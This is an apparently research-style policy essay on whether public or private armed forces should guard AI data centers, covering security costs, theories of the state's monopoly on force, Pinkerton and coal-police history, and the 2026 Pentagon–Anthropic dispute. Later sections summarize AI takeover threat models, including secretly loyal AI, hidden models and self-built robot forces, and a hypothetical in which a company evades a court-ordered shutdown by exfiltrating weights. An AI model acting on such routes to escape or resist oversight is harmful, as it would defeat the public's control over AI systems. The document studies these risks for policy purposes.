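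A 2011 House committee report concluded that private screening companies under federal supervision were more efficient and cheaper than federal screeners, according to HSToday's *House Committee Report Disputes TSA Findings On Private Airport Screening* (2011). The committee compared federal screening at Los Angeles with private screening at San Francisco. Two airports are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and the committee's chairman, John Mica, was already a leading critic of federal screening.

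Before September 11, airlines hired private screening companies, which followed looser federal rules and paid low wages. At 19 large airports, screener turnover averaged 126 percent in a single year. Private screeners performed about as well as federal ones only after the government imposed stricter rules and higher pay. An AI company's own force would probably also need outside standards, since the company could otherwise save money on training.

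### What prevents a clean comparison

Guards at different sites face different threats. The Y-12 activists wanted publicity and surrendered, and the White House intruder was one disturbed man, so neither case resembles an armed team coming to destroy accelerators. A site may also have a clean record either because its guards deter attackers or because nobody wants to attack it, and there is usually no way to tell which.

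Secrecy also keeps outsiders from telling whether public or private guards do better. Homeland Security withholds the details of screeners' performance, the Federal Protective Service restricts details of its covert tests, and the NRC does not name plants that fail mock attacks. These agencies have good reason not to publish a list of weak sites, but secrecy protects officials and contractors from embarrassment too.

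The government also writes the rules for both public and private forces and often judges the results. TSA runs the federal screening force and evaluates the private companies that compete with it. At Y-12, NNSA graded a security system that it had designed and funded. When private guards follow government rules under government supervision, their performance is weak evidence of what a company would do with more freedom.

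Even with better access, there would be too little data to compare the forces. If one force stopped 80 percent of mock attacks and another stopped 70 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 290 mock attacks on each. American nuclear plants together face roughly 20 a year, so reaching that number for one force would take about 15 years, and a handful of AI sites would need much longer. Governments will have to choose an arrangement for AI sites without knowing which force would stop more attacks.

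### What the employer does change

A public force would not automatically have good training or pay. Convoy agents spent a third of their time training, while Secret Service officers got less than half an hour of training in a year. The government set minimum pay for private screeners, and it could do the same for a company-run armed force. Both kinds of force have also been poorly supervised. At Y-12, private companies cut patrols and left cameras broken, and federal officials knew about many of the problems but did not act.

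Whether a force is public or private matters more for how it punishes and admits failure. A company can usually dismiss a guard faster than a government can, and a government can replace a whole contractor, as it did at Y-12. Replacing a public police force is much harder. Both kinds of force hide bad results, since nobody likes to admit failure, but a contractor also has a financial motive because it wants its contract renewed.

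POGO suspected that the contractor at Pantex kept production on full schedule during the strike because its bonuses depended on production. An AI developer could be similarly tempted to keep a computing hall running if its security chief wanted to shut it down during an important training run. A public commander would not lose a bonus, but might be too quick to stop work because the company would bear the cost.

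Unlike these contractors, who were guarding the government's property, a developer with its own force would lose its own chips and perhaps its most valuable model if the guards failed. That gives it a stronger reason to pay for good guards, at least up to the value of what it would lose. It has less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people, such as a foreign state's use of stolen weights.

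Companies can also choose between hiring guards directly and using a security firm. In 2007 a television station broadcast video of Wackenhut guards asleep at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's owner, Exelon, ended the contract there and began employing the guards itself. This removed one company from the chain of responsibility, but it also left Exelon alone to detect any later lapses.

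### What each kind of force costs

The clearest cost comparison comes from airports, where TSA estimated that private screening would cost 3 percent more than federal screening in 2011. Its earlier estimate had left out some of the federal government's costs, which made private screening look more expensive than it was. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011) judged the revised method a more reasonable basis for comparison. The gap is small partly because federal law requires similar pay for private and federal screeners.

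Figures for armed or uniformed guards are much rougher:

- The contract guards at federal buildings cost $1.7 billion in 2024, or about $130,000 each, including the companies' overhead and profit.
- The Energy Department spent slightly more than half of its $862 million field security budget on guards in 2008, according to testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Protective Forces at the Department of Energy* (2011). Divided among the 2,715 officers and supervisors at the six main sites, that comes to about $160,000 each. The true figure was lower because the budget also covered other sites.
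- Britain's nuclear police, at just under £100,000 per employee, cost about the same as a contract guard at an American federal building.

These forces do different jobs, and British wages are lower than American ones, so the figures do not show which kind of employer is cheaper. GAO could not estimate what federal guards would cost at the weapons sites because the cost depended on choices the department had not made, such as how many people to hire and how much overtime to use. Overtime could account for up to half of guards' pay for the hours they worked.

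For an AI developer, the amount of training would probably affect the cost of a guard force more than the choice of employer. The earlier estimate of 51 responders, at $7.7 million a year, assumed 160 hours of training each. If they trained for a third of their working time, as the convoy agents did, the site would need about 70 people and $10.5 million a year, an increase of more than a third. A 3 percent difference between employers would add about $230,000.

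## Must armed force belong to the state?

Neither public nor private guards have clearly performed better or cost less. Some philosophers and judges think a company should not use certain kinds of force even if its guards perform as well as the police, while others think who employs the guards matters only for its effects. The dispute depends on what the state's monopoly on force requires.

### Weber's definition

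In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the community that, in a particular territory, succeeds in claiming a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". By "legitimate" Weber meant what people accept as legitimate, so the definition describes modern states without showing that they deserve their monopoly.

Weber added that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits it. A state that licenses a company's guards, and can withdraw the license, therefore keeps its monopoly under the literal definition. The drone bill and North Carolina's company police are both consistent with that monopoly, but a company force armed in defiance of the law would not be.

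A company force fits less easily with Weber's distinction, in the same lecture, between states whose administrators own the equipment of government and states that own it themselves. The modern state grew as rulers took arms, money and offices away from people who had held them in their own right. A company that buys the rifles, pays the guards and picks their commander has some of what those rulers took away, even if it holds a permit.

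### What the monopoly might require

People who invoke the monopoly on force may be making any of three claims:

- **Only the state may authorize force.** Anyone who uses it needs the law's permission.
- **Only the state may command force.** Government officers must direct the guards, even if a company employs or pays them.
- **Only public officials may use force.** Private employees may not, however closely the government directs them.

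Weber's definition supports only the claim that force needs the state's authorization, which few people other than anarchists dispute. The claim that only public officials may use force cannot cover all force, because ordinary law lets people defend themselves, so its supporters have to explain which kinds it covers.

### The argument for public officials

Two Israeli legal scholars, Dorfman and Harel (2012), in *The Case Against Privatization*, made the argument about private prisons and mercenaries. They expanded it in a 2024 book, *Reclaiming the Public*. Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, reviewed the book critically. As Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets it out, the reasoning runs as follows:

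1. Some acts achieve their purpose only if the political community performs them. Punishment expresses the public's condemnation of a crime, and a war of self-defense has to be the country's own act.
2. People act for the community only when they defer to its judgment. Someone who does the same thing on private judgment performs a private act.
3. Orders leave many decisions open, so deference takes more than obedience. Officials need a shared practice for working out what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to step in and change it.
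4. Private firms normally lack such a practice. They have their own purposes, and a contract gives them a right to make some decisions without interference.
5. A contractor who follows the state's orders exactly therefore still does not perform the state's act, and the punishment or war loses its justification.

This reasoning would count against the drone bill's liability clause, which treats company guards' actions as federal actions. If Dorfman and Harel are right, Congress cannot make a guard's decision the state's own act just by labeling it that way.

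However, the argument may not apply to most guarding, because a guard who stops an intruder is preventing harm, not punishing anyone. The argument is stronger for attacks by a foreign state's agents, which would best justify an armed force, because fighting them looks more like national self-defense. Dorfman and Harel gave examples of inherently public acts but no complete test, and Volokh criticized them for leaving the boundary unclear.

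Dorfman and Harel also made a weaker claim about public services in general. *Against Privatization as Such* (2015) argues that privatization cuts citizens off from decisions and erodes their sense of shared responsibility. If a deputy shoots a protester outside a data center, local voters can hold the elected sheriff responsible. If a company guard does it, they have no vote on who runs the company.

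### Cordelli and private judgment

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, makes a broader argument in *The Privatized State* (2020). She starts from Immanuel Kant's idea that freedom means not being subject to another person's private will. Without a state, people must judge their own rights, and anyone who enforces their own judgment subjects others to their private will, even if the judgment is correct. A democratic state solves this problem by settling rights through a procedure that everyone has reason to accept.

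Laws leave gaps, and the people who fill those gaps decide what others may do. Cordelli argued that these people must therefore have a valid mandate, act in the name of all for public reasons, and stay within what the public authorized. In her view, private organizations fail these conditions because they are free to pursue their own aims and lack a civil service's habit of setting private purposes aside. Governments that privatize widely also lose the skills they need to supervise their contractors.

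Her argument applies well to a company guard who must decide whether a journalist's drone is a "credible threat", which the drone bill does not define. It is weaker when a gunman is shooting at staff, because the guard then has little to interpret.

Cordelli conceded that individual acts of privatization may be harmless until there are enough of them to endanger self-government. Private armed forces at a few AI sites would probably not be enough by themselves, but they would add to existing private policing.

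### Israel's private prison

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorized one privately run prison. The law allowed its staff to isolate inmates for up to 48 hours, use reasonable force to search them, and use firearms to prevent escapes. In *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), Israel's Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one.

Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, reasoned that the state may deprive someone of liberty only to serve an essential public interest, so it matters whether the jailer acts mainly for the public or for profit. She also reasoned that organized force gains democratic legitimacy when state bodies use it under public rules, which reduce the danger of abuse. She concluded that a private prison would violate inmates' liberty and dignity even if it treated them exactly as a public prison would.

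Justice Edmond Levy dissented. He thought the law replaced the state's direct powers with supervisory ones, and he wanted to see how the prison worked before judging it. Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, called the court's analysis "profoundly non-empirical" because it assumed, without evidence, what a profit-making prison would do.

Beinisch wrote that the state has exclusive authority over "organized force in general", which could include an armed company force. But the court declined to rule on other private powers, such as those of staff at psychiatric institutions or private lawyers who act as prosecutors, and suggested that these were less closely tied to the state's core functions. A guard who detains an intruder until the police arrive also has much less power over that person than a prison does over an inmate.

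The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. American courts allow private prisons and protect inmates' constitutional rights in them, although the remedies can differ.

### The case for judging by results

Volokh thinks the government can fix most of the problems that critics find in private force by changing the contract or the law. If the problem is weak political control, a contract can let officials overrule the firm at any time and end the contract without penalty. Firms would accept such terms if paid enough.

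Dorfman and Harel conceded that a private firm's employees could in principle count as public officials, but only if the firm gave up its private purposes and deferred to the state on everything connected with the task. They called this possibility "fantastic". Volokh replied that profit-seeking firms agree to demanding terms all the time. He also argued that Dorfman and Harel were objecting to a type of organization and not to privatization, since some private bodies could meet the conditions and some public bodies might not.

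The two sides also disagree about independent agencies, which politicians cannot direct day to day. Dorfman and Harel accept these agencies because their freedom exists only to serve the public, which may take it back, whereas a contractor has a right to its freedom under the contract. Volokh answers that a government can let a contract expire, or break it and pay damages, but may need a new law to control an agency.

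Volokh's position depends on governments writing strict rules and enforcing them, which federal officials failed to do with the broken cameras at Y-12. Volokh would treat this failure as a reason to write a better contract, and warned against inferring from past failures that privatization must fail. That is a fair reply to a philosophical objection, but legislators have to consider how well their own agency is likely to enforce the rules.

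Volokh also pointed out that the law already lets private people use force. Shopkeepers may detain suspected thieves, and private police usually rely on rights that everyone has. This argument defends ordinary private guards well, but it is weaker for a company-run armed force, which would exist to have powers that other people lack. A legislature that let company guards carry machine guns or shoot to protect model weights would need a separate reason for giving them those powers.

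### Nozick's protection agencies

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies fight or agree on a way to settle the dispute. Eventually one agency, or a network of agencies that follow common rules, dominates each area.

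Some people enforce their own rights instead of joining the dominant protection agency. The agency may stop them from using unreliable methods against its clients, but this leaves them less able to protect themselves. Nozick thought the agency must compensate them, and that the cheapest way is to protect them too. The agency then controls the use of force in its territory and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state.

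If Nozick is right, private people as well as public officials can use armed force legitimately, and a state is a protection agency that came to dominate its rivals. In his account, the dominant agency still ends up deciding whose methods are reliable enough, much as a government does when it licenses guards. His account therefore supports licensed company guards better than it supports a company that sets its own rules for when to shoot.

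Nozick offered the story as a possible route to a state, not as the history of any real one. Some theories justify the state's monopoly by its ability to end the uncertainty of life without a government. Billy Christmas of King's College London has objected that they do not adequately explain why ending that uncertainty requires a monopoly on coercion in particular. Perhaps a shared court system could settle disputes while private agencies enforced its decisions.

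### Three guards

| | Guard at an American nuclear plant | American railroad police officer | British nuclear police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the state authorize the force? | Yes, under state law, with NRC approval for machine guns | Yes, through a state commission | Yes, through Parliament |
| Does the state command it? | No, the plant's supervisors do, under an approved plan | Mostly no, because the railroad assigns the work | Yes, through a chief constable |
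| Is the guard a public official? | No | In part, with police powers but a private employer | Yes |

Both of the stricter claims rule out private guards at nuclear plants, yet the United States has relied on such guards for decades. Anyone who holds those claims without exception must conclude that the whole system is wrong. It is easier to hold that defending a site against attackers does not require public officials. The NRC's rules also limit how much the guards can act on private judgment.

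The railroad officer is a harder case because the officer has a badge and police powers, including the power to arrest, but the railroad decides which yards the officer patrols. Volokh's definition counts the officer as private because the employer is not part of the government. Dorfman and Harel would ask whether politicians can guide the officer's work, and would probably also consider the officer private. This problem would be greater with an AI company's police than with its armed guards, because police choose whom to stop and which offenses to pursue.

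The British officer passes all three tests, although nuclear companies pay most of the force's costs. None of the three claims is about money, but Weber's lecture also discussed what keeps an administrative staff loyal. He named material reward and social honor, and thought the fear of losing them was decisive. By that reasoning, an officer's loyalty depends largely on who can take away the officer's pay. A site manager cannot stop a British officer's wages, because the companies pay the force and the force pays its officers. A company that could cancel the arrangement would have more influence, especially over senior officers.

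### The 2026 argument over AI companies

The state's monopoly on force became part of the debate about AI companies in March 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson started from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comparing the sale of advanced chips to China with the sale of nuclear weapons to North Korea.

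Thompson took the comparison to nuclear weapons literally. If AI matters as much as they do, he argued, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the American military, and no government would tolerate such an "independent power structure". He therefore thought that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. He acknowledged that models were not yet that powerful.

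Thompson also thought that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI, but kept this separate from the main argument, which was about what any armed government will accept, democratic or not. That argument is mostly a prediction, so it does not show that a government would be right to destroy such a company.

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that a state must be stronger than any private militia to make laws and keep people safe. People in the AI industry expect their systems to become as powerful as nuclear weapons, which no government would let a company own. Smith concluded that AI companies must either submit to the state's monopoly on force or try to overthrow the state, even though he disliked the administration's conduct and counted Amodei as a friend.

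Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, took the other side in an essay called "Clawed", which Smith quoted at length. Ball granted that it does not sound right for companies to limit how the military uses technology. But the contract with Anthropic was lawful, and two administrations had agreed to its terms. Ball thought the department should simply have canceled it and explained why. Instead, the department threatened the company with a designation meant for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. Ball summed up the message to American business as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business", and saw it as an attack on private property.

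Smith and Thompson asked who would win if a company and the government wanted different things, while Ball asked what the government may lawfully do to get its way. A state can have a monopoly on force and still be bound by contracts and courts, so Ball could accept Weber's definition and still object. The disagreement is greatest if AI becomes as dangerous as Smith and Thompson supposed, because they thought ordinary property rights would then give way.

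### What the argument means for guards

None of the three essays is about guards. Weber's version of the monopoly depends on whether people accept the state as the source of the right to use force, while Smith's depends on whether the state would win a fight. Fifty guards with rifles could not defeat the American military, and Smith accepted that private citizens may own guns. His argument therefore does not rule out a licensed company force at a data center.

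There is a reason to limit a company's private armed force if the company already controls something that could rival the state's power, because its guards must not be able to keep the state out. A license could require the guards to admit officers who have a valid warrant or court order, and to stand down if those officers take charge. The guards' weapons also matter, because rifles that can stop a small team of saboteurs are much less of a problem for the state than air defenses would be.

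The United States uses private contractors' employees to guard its nuclear weapons plants, though the government owns the sites and writes the rules. The comparison with nuclear weapons therefore does not show that public officers must guard AI developers. Taken literally, it is a better argument for government control of the most dangerous models than for changing who employs the guards.

Ball's objection matters most for a public force, because its officers would answer to the same government that had threatened Anthropic. A company might therefore reasonably want the law to confine them to protecting the site. A public force under government command would satisfy all three claims about the monopoly on force, but none of those claims limits what the government may tell its officers to do.

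## Would armed company forces give AI developers too much power?

Armed company forces could add to power concentration, in which so few people hold economic, political or coercive power that others can no longer check them. AI developers already have a great deal of money and a technology that governments want. A company could turn its guards against officials, employees or critics, and voters cannot remove the executives who give the orders. A government could also misuse its officers, for example against a company it dislikes. A few dozen armed guards at each site would add little to a developer's power against the state, but more to its power over individuals. Replacing the guards with machines could increase the developer's power much more.

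### What a developer could use guards for

Officials can do much of their oversight of AI without a visit, by testing models on their own computers or over a network. But they would have to enter a company's site to count its chips or check that a training run has stopped, and whoever controls the gate can delay them. Unarmed guards can already delay an inspector while a manager calls a lawyer, so arming the guards would make a difference only if the inspector returned with a warrant and the company still refused entry.

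Guards have power over the people who work at a site. They search bags, watch cameras and walk dismissed staff to the door. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials to report a suspected violation of the law, but a guard cannot tell an employee taking confidential files to a regulator from one taking them to a foreign buyer. A law that let guards shoot to stop the theft of model weights, as the Energy Department's guards may shoot to stop the theft of plutonium, would therefore endanger some whistleblowers as well as spies. Most whistleblowers would carry emails or test results, which are much smaller files than weights, but the law might still frighten them.

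Company police with arrest powers could also detain protesters and reporters on company land. An arrest can end a protest even if prosecutors later drop the charge.

A company's armed force could expand beyond its site in small, reasonable steps. Executives need protection at home, trucks full of chips need escorts, and company police might ask for the multi-state powers that railroad police have. These steps would put armed company guards on public roads and outside private houses, which is what many Americans objected to in the late nineteenth century.

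### Homestead

In 1892, workers at Andrew Carnegie's steel mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, were in a dispute with the company over wages and their union. Carnegie's manager, Henry Clay Frick, hired about 300 men from the Pinkerton National Detective Agency to take control of the mill. They arrived by barge before dawn on July 6, armed with Winchester rifles. Thousands of strikers and their families met them at the riverbank, and the two sides exchanged fire on and off all day until the Pinkertons surrendered. ExplorePAHistory's *Great Battle of Homestead* reports 12 deaths.

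After the company's private force of Pinkertons failed, the governor sent 8,500 National Guard soldiers, about 28 for every Pinkerton. The soldiers secured the mill, and Frick reopened it with replacement workers, as the company wanted. The union gave up in November.

One of the Pinkerton men later described the day to Congress, and Reading the American Past's *Pinkerton Guard Testimony, 1893* reprints part of his account. About 40 of the men were regular Pinkerton detectives. Many of the others had signed on as watchmen, and on the train from Chicago the detectives would not let them leave the cars. When a leader announced a charge up the hill, the witness found about 150 men hiding in bunks and under mattresses. He decided to look after his own life and, if anyone complained, to say that he no longer worked for the agency. By the afternoon most of the men wanted to surrender, but the old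 detectives held out.

The witness had reason to play down his own part, but the account suggests that people hired to watch a gate may not be willing to fight a battle for their employer. However, the Pinkertons faced an angry crowd, and guards might behave differently toward four polite officials with a document.

Congress reacted by barring the federal government from hiring the agency's employees, first for a year and then, in March 1893, permanently. The ban, known as the Anti-Pinkerton Act, is still in the U.S. Code (2010). It covers anyone who works for "the Pinkerton Detective Agency, or similar organization", but it restricts only the federal government and the District of Columbia, so steel companies could keep hiring Pinkertons. Pennsylvania outlawed bringing in armed guards from other states.

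No court interpreted the federal act until 1977, when an appeals court ruled that an organization was "similar" only if it hired out mercenary, quasi-military forces as strikebreakers and armed guards. GAO adopted this reading the next year and added that a firm does not become a quasi-military force just because it supplies armed guards. Neither the court nor GAO defined "quasi-military force." In *Brian X. Scott* (2006), GAO applied the test to contracts for armed convoy escorts and base guards in wartime Iraq. It found no violation, partly because the guards could not take part in offensive operations and had to call for military help if attacked.

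If the act permits those contracts, it is unlikely to stop the government from hiring a security firm to guard an AI data center. The act does not cover a developer's own force, because the developer would not be hiring that force out to the government.

### Pennsylvania's Coal and Iron Police

Pennsylvania's coal companies had police power, which the Pinkertons at Homestead lacked. In 1865 the state let railroads employ their own police, and in 1866 it extended this right to the owners of coal mines, furnaces and rolling mills. An owner sent the governor a list of names for police commissions. Nobody checked the backgrounds of those listed, according to *Law & Order*, a local history, and a commission cost nothing until the state introduced a $1 fee in 1871.

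Each company police officer in Pennsylvania had the powers of a Philadelphia policeman in any county where he had recorded his oath and commission. The companies paid and commanded the officers, who numbered 5,000 by 1900, according to a University of Maryland history. In 1902 the governor granted 4,512 private police commissions. Pennsylvania founded its own state police in 1905 with 228 men.

The officers were supposed to protect company property and the homes of company officials. *Coal and Iron Police*, another local history, records that they also broke strikes and evicted miners' families, and that people in some towns accused them of assault, kidnapping, rape and murder. In 1897 armed men shot dead 19 striking miners at Lattimer. ExplorePAHistory's *Pennsylvania State Police, circa 1910* attributes the killings to the Coal and Iron Police, but a county sheriff led the men who fired,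 so public officials share the blame.

A federal commission that investigated the coal strike of 1902 found that the Coal and Iron Police had, on the whole, acted responsibly. But it also found that their presence provoked conflict and that enough "bad characters" had joined to discredit the rest, according to ExplorePAHistory. The commission recommended regular police appointed and paid by the county or state. Pennsylvania's legislature created the state police in 1905 but kept the company police as well. Many miners distrusted both forces and expected the state to use its new one to crush dissent, according to ExplorePAHistory.

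The 1866 law let the governor refuse any appointment and revoke any commission at any time, which looks like a strong safeguard on paper. Woodruff, the state's attorney general, advised the governor in *Coal & Iron Police* (1926) that this power extended to revoking every commission a company held. He thought the legislature had foreseen that police chosen and paid by coal companies might become a means of "grave oppression". He also noted that complaints about the treatment of striking miners had recurred for sixty years.

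Reform came only after company police beat a miner named John Barkoski to death in 1929. That year Governor John Fisher outlawed "undue violence" in arrests and the unnecessary display of weapons. On June 30, 1931, Governor Gifford Pinchot revoked all the company police commissions, 65 years after the legislature gave governors the power to revoke them.

An AI developer could not easily repeat this history, because a coal company often owned the miners' houses and employed most of the town, whereas a data center has few workers and they mostly live elsewhere. SpaceX's town of Starbase is a closer match to a coal town. The 65-year delay is more relevant, because laws for guards at AI developers would probably also rely on an official who can withdraw a permit. That official may hesitate if the company is important to the economy, as the coal companies were in Pennsylvania.

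The federal government considered a different limit. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of the Attorney General* (1939), Attorney General Frank Murphy told a Senate subcommittee that some large corporations were "usurping the function of policing" with armed guards. Murphy supported a bill that would have barred employers from using armed guards away from their premises and from keeping munitions at the workplace, while still allowing guards on the premises. The bill never became law, but its limit on where armed guards could operate is useful for AI, because most of the abuses in the coalfields depended on power over people's homes and streets.

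### Officials at the gate

Suppose a federal court orders a developer to halt a training run at a rural data center. The court sends four deputy U.S. marshals and two technicians to make sure the machines stop. Ten of the site's 51 armed responders are on duty. An executive tells them by phone to keep the gate shut because the company is about to appeal.

The executive's instruction would not protect the guards legally. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the parties to a case must obey a court's order until a court reverses it, even if the order turns out to be wrong. Forcibly resisting a federal officer with a deadly weapon is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can seek at least five more years for carrying a gun during a violent crime, and at least 30 if it is a machine gun, so heavier weapons would expose the guards to longer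 sentences. Guards may use force to remove trespassers, but officers who enter under a court order are not trespassing.

Delay would also cost the company money. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter for missing a deadline to hand over records under a search warrant. The fine started at $50,000 and doubled daily, so Twitter owed $350,000 for being three days late. At that rate the total would pass $1 billion on the fifteenth day. Judges can also jail executives until they comply, or appoint someone else to carry out the order at the company's expense.

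Ten people with rifles could easily stop four deputies, but their advantage would not last. The timetable below is hypothetical, but officials could take each step.

| Time since the refusal | What officials could do | What the guards could still do |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Withdraw to the road and call for help | Keep everyone out |
| First evening | Bring dozens of officers and close the roads | Hold the gate, but without a relief shift |
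| Second day | Arrest executives and have the utility cut the power | Delay entry, at growing risk to themselves |
| First week | Bring hundreds of officers, or wait | Surrender or shoot |

The Marshals Service has nearly 4,000 deputies, and the FBI has more than 10,000 agents. A large data center uses as much electricity as a city, and the utility can disconnect it, so officials would not have to storm the building. Backup generators would run out of fuel, usually within a day or two. A site with its own gas plant could run longer, but somebody can shut off the pipeline that supplies it.

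The delay would do little for the training run. An extra day adds about 1 percent to a 90-day run, too little to justify risking prison. The company could gain more by using the first hour to hide the model and any evidence. Copying a two-terabyte model to another country takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. Destroying an encryption key takes seconds, so the company could use the encryption that protects its weights from theft to make evidence unreadable to investigators. But executives who hear about the order could do both without armed guards, and a locked door might give them enough time.

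Governments do not always use their superior force. In April 2014, federal officers enforcing court orders were removing the rancher Cliven Bundy's cattle from public land in Nevada. Hundreds of his supporters gathered, some with rifles, and the officers released the cattle and left. An AI company would be easier to pressure than a rancher, since it needs electricity, banks, customers and staff who can resign. Still, officials might wait days to avoid a gunfight, especially if engineers were inside the building.

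The guards would face prison for protecting someone else's training run, and many would work for a security firm that could lose its license. If each of the ten had a 20 percent chance of obeying the executive and decided independently, the chance that at least six would obey is under 1 percent. In practice guards watch one another, as the frightened men on the barges did, so they would probably all obey or all back down. A company could make obedience more likely by giving guards valuable shares or hiring people devoted to its founder. It could also tell them that the visitors were impostors, which might be believable because real attackers might send impostors.

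Most likely, the guards would hold the visitors at the gate for an hour or two and then let them in. The company's lawyers might win more time from an appeals court, which can suspend an order within hours. The greater danger is that somebody shoots by mistake while armed strangers argue about the order. The outcome would be less certain if officials disagreed. For example, a governor who sided with the company against a federal agency would give the guards an official reason to refuse entry.

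### If the guards no longer have to agree

Limits on an armed force depend on people who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that safeguard. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. Developers could build loyalties into these systems that testers fail to find, and a few people could keep the best AI capabilities for themselves.

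The report describes four ways to seize power with military AI. Three involve systems the armed forces have already deployed: a leader controls them through a flawed chain of command, a developer has made them secretly loyal, or an attacker hacks them. In the fourth, someone secretly builds a new force. Forethought's example is a company that automates its own research and then physical work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack key officials and patrol the capital. Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), an interview with one of the report's three writers, calls this route "self-built hard power".

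The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. According to Forethought, many researchers and industry leaders think this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. Others disagree, but Forethought judged it likely enough to be worth studying. The argument does not assume that AI reliably does what its makers want or that one company leads the field, though a single leader would make a coup much easier. In a shorter post, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compared their argument with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. Both start from superhuman AI, but in a coup a small group controls it.

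Davidson also told Wiblin he was concerned because military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and democracy has been the exception over most of history. He thought a country might also stop needing healthy, empowered citizens to compete with other countries, which would remove a reason for rulers to look after them.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of AI, makes a related case in "Could a company overpower nations?", an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, that lead could become an enormous gap in ability. The police and the military might then depend on one company's AI for protection, and that AI might be loyal to the company. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

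Cotra proposes two remedies, both concerning models. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check compliance with both. Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but warns that a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe.

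Both arguments depend most on how large a lead the company has over its rivals and the government. Forethought concedes that different groups could keep each other in check if they all had access to the same capabilities, and rival companies and governments would also be using AI. Ben Thompson predicted in the Anthropic dispute that no government would tolerate an independent power structure, which implies that the state would act before a company became strong enough to resist. That is plausible if officials can see what the company has, but Forethought argues that a company might hide its best models, and that robots could build weapons without any employee who might report it.

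For now, factories need land, electricity, suppliers and workers, all of which leave traces. Forethought accepts that people would notice a private army today and stop it long before it could challenge a national military. But Cotra notes that AI already finds so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to fix them in time. This helps cyberattackers more than armed attackers.

Human guards would add almost nothing to the power of a company that had the drones in Forethought's example. A legal company force could matter before then, by making suspicious purchases look normal. If a developer with no permit bought rifles, armored vehicles and drone jammers, somebody would ask why, but a developer with a licensed force would have a ready explanation. The jammers might also work against police drones.

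Replacing guards with armed machines would remove the human reluctance that made resistance at the gate so unlikely. The robot dogs now used at some data centers only patrol. If the law let a company arm them, one executive could give an order without needing ten people willing to risk prison. The drone bill already raises a similar question, because it would not require a person to approve each shot at a drone.

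### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Supporters of company guards can fairly point out in reply that armed private guards have protected American nuclear plants for decades, and no plant appears to have used them to keep out the government. These forces are small, stay at the plant, and generally have no police powers over the public. They are much more like the guards Murphy's bill would have allowed than like the Coal and Iron Police.

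In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the owner to shut it down. The plant had armed guards and the shutdown was very expensive, but the owner obeyed. The first reactor did not restart for about two years.

A further point in the reply is that fifty-one responders, at $7.7 million a year, are a tiny part of a company that can spend billions on one data center. If such a company became too powerful, the likely causes would be its models, its money and the government's dependence on both, all of which would remain if its guards were banned.

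Nuclear plants are easier to control than AI data centers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating plant who have a right to immediate access, so a guard who turned one away would alert the regulator the same day. An AI data center has no resident inspectors and no operating license that a regulator could revoke, and the federal government might not know there was anything to inspect.

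A reactor also gives its owner no help in a fight with the government. It makes electricity, in the same amount for decades. An AI model might help its owner hack a network, plan a campaign or design a weapon, and next year's model will probably do these things better. The owner of Peach Bottom had nothing to gain from holding out for another day. An AI executive who believed that a few more days of training would leave no one able to stop the company might think it worth holding out, though the guards would still have to agree.

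The nuclear record therefore supports a small force of human guards who stay on the site and have no police powers, if inspectors already have access. It provides little evidence about company police with commissions in several states, and none about armed machines. Without inspectors, the public would have to trust the developer in a way that it has never had to trust the owner of a nuclear plant.

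## Could government guards be used to seize or pressure AI developers?

Public officers guarding an AI developer would answer to a government, and governments can misuse armed force too. A president or minister could use them to enforce an unlawful order, keep employees out, report on who comes and goes, or take the model weights for a small group's purposes. No government appears to guard an AI developer this way yet, so nobody knows how such a force would behave. But in 2026 the US government twice used other powers against the AI developer Anthropic, and soldiers elsewhere have forced their way into data centers.

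### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for warfare in which machines could kill without a human decision.

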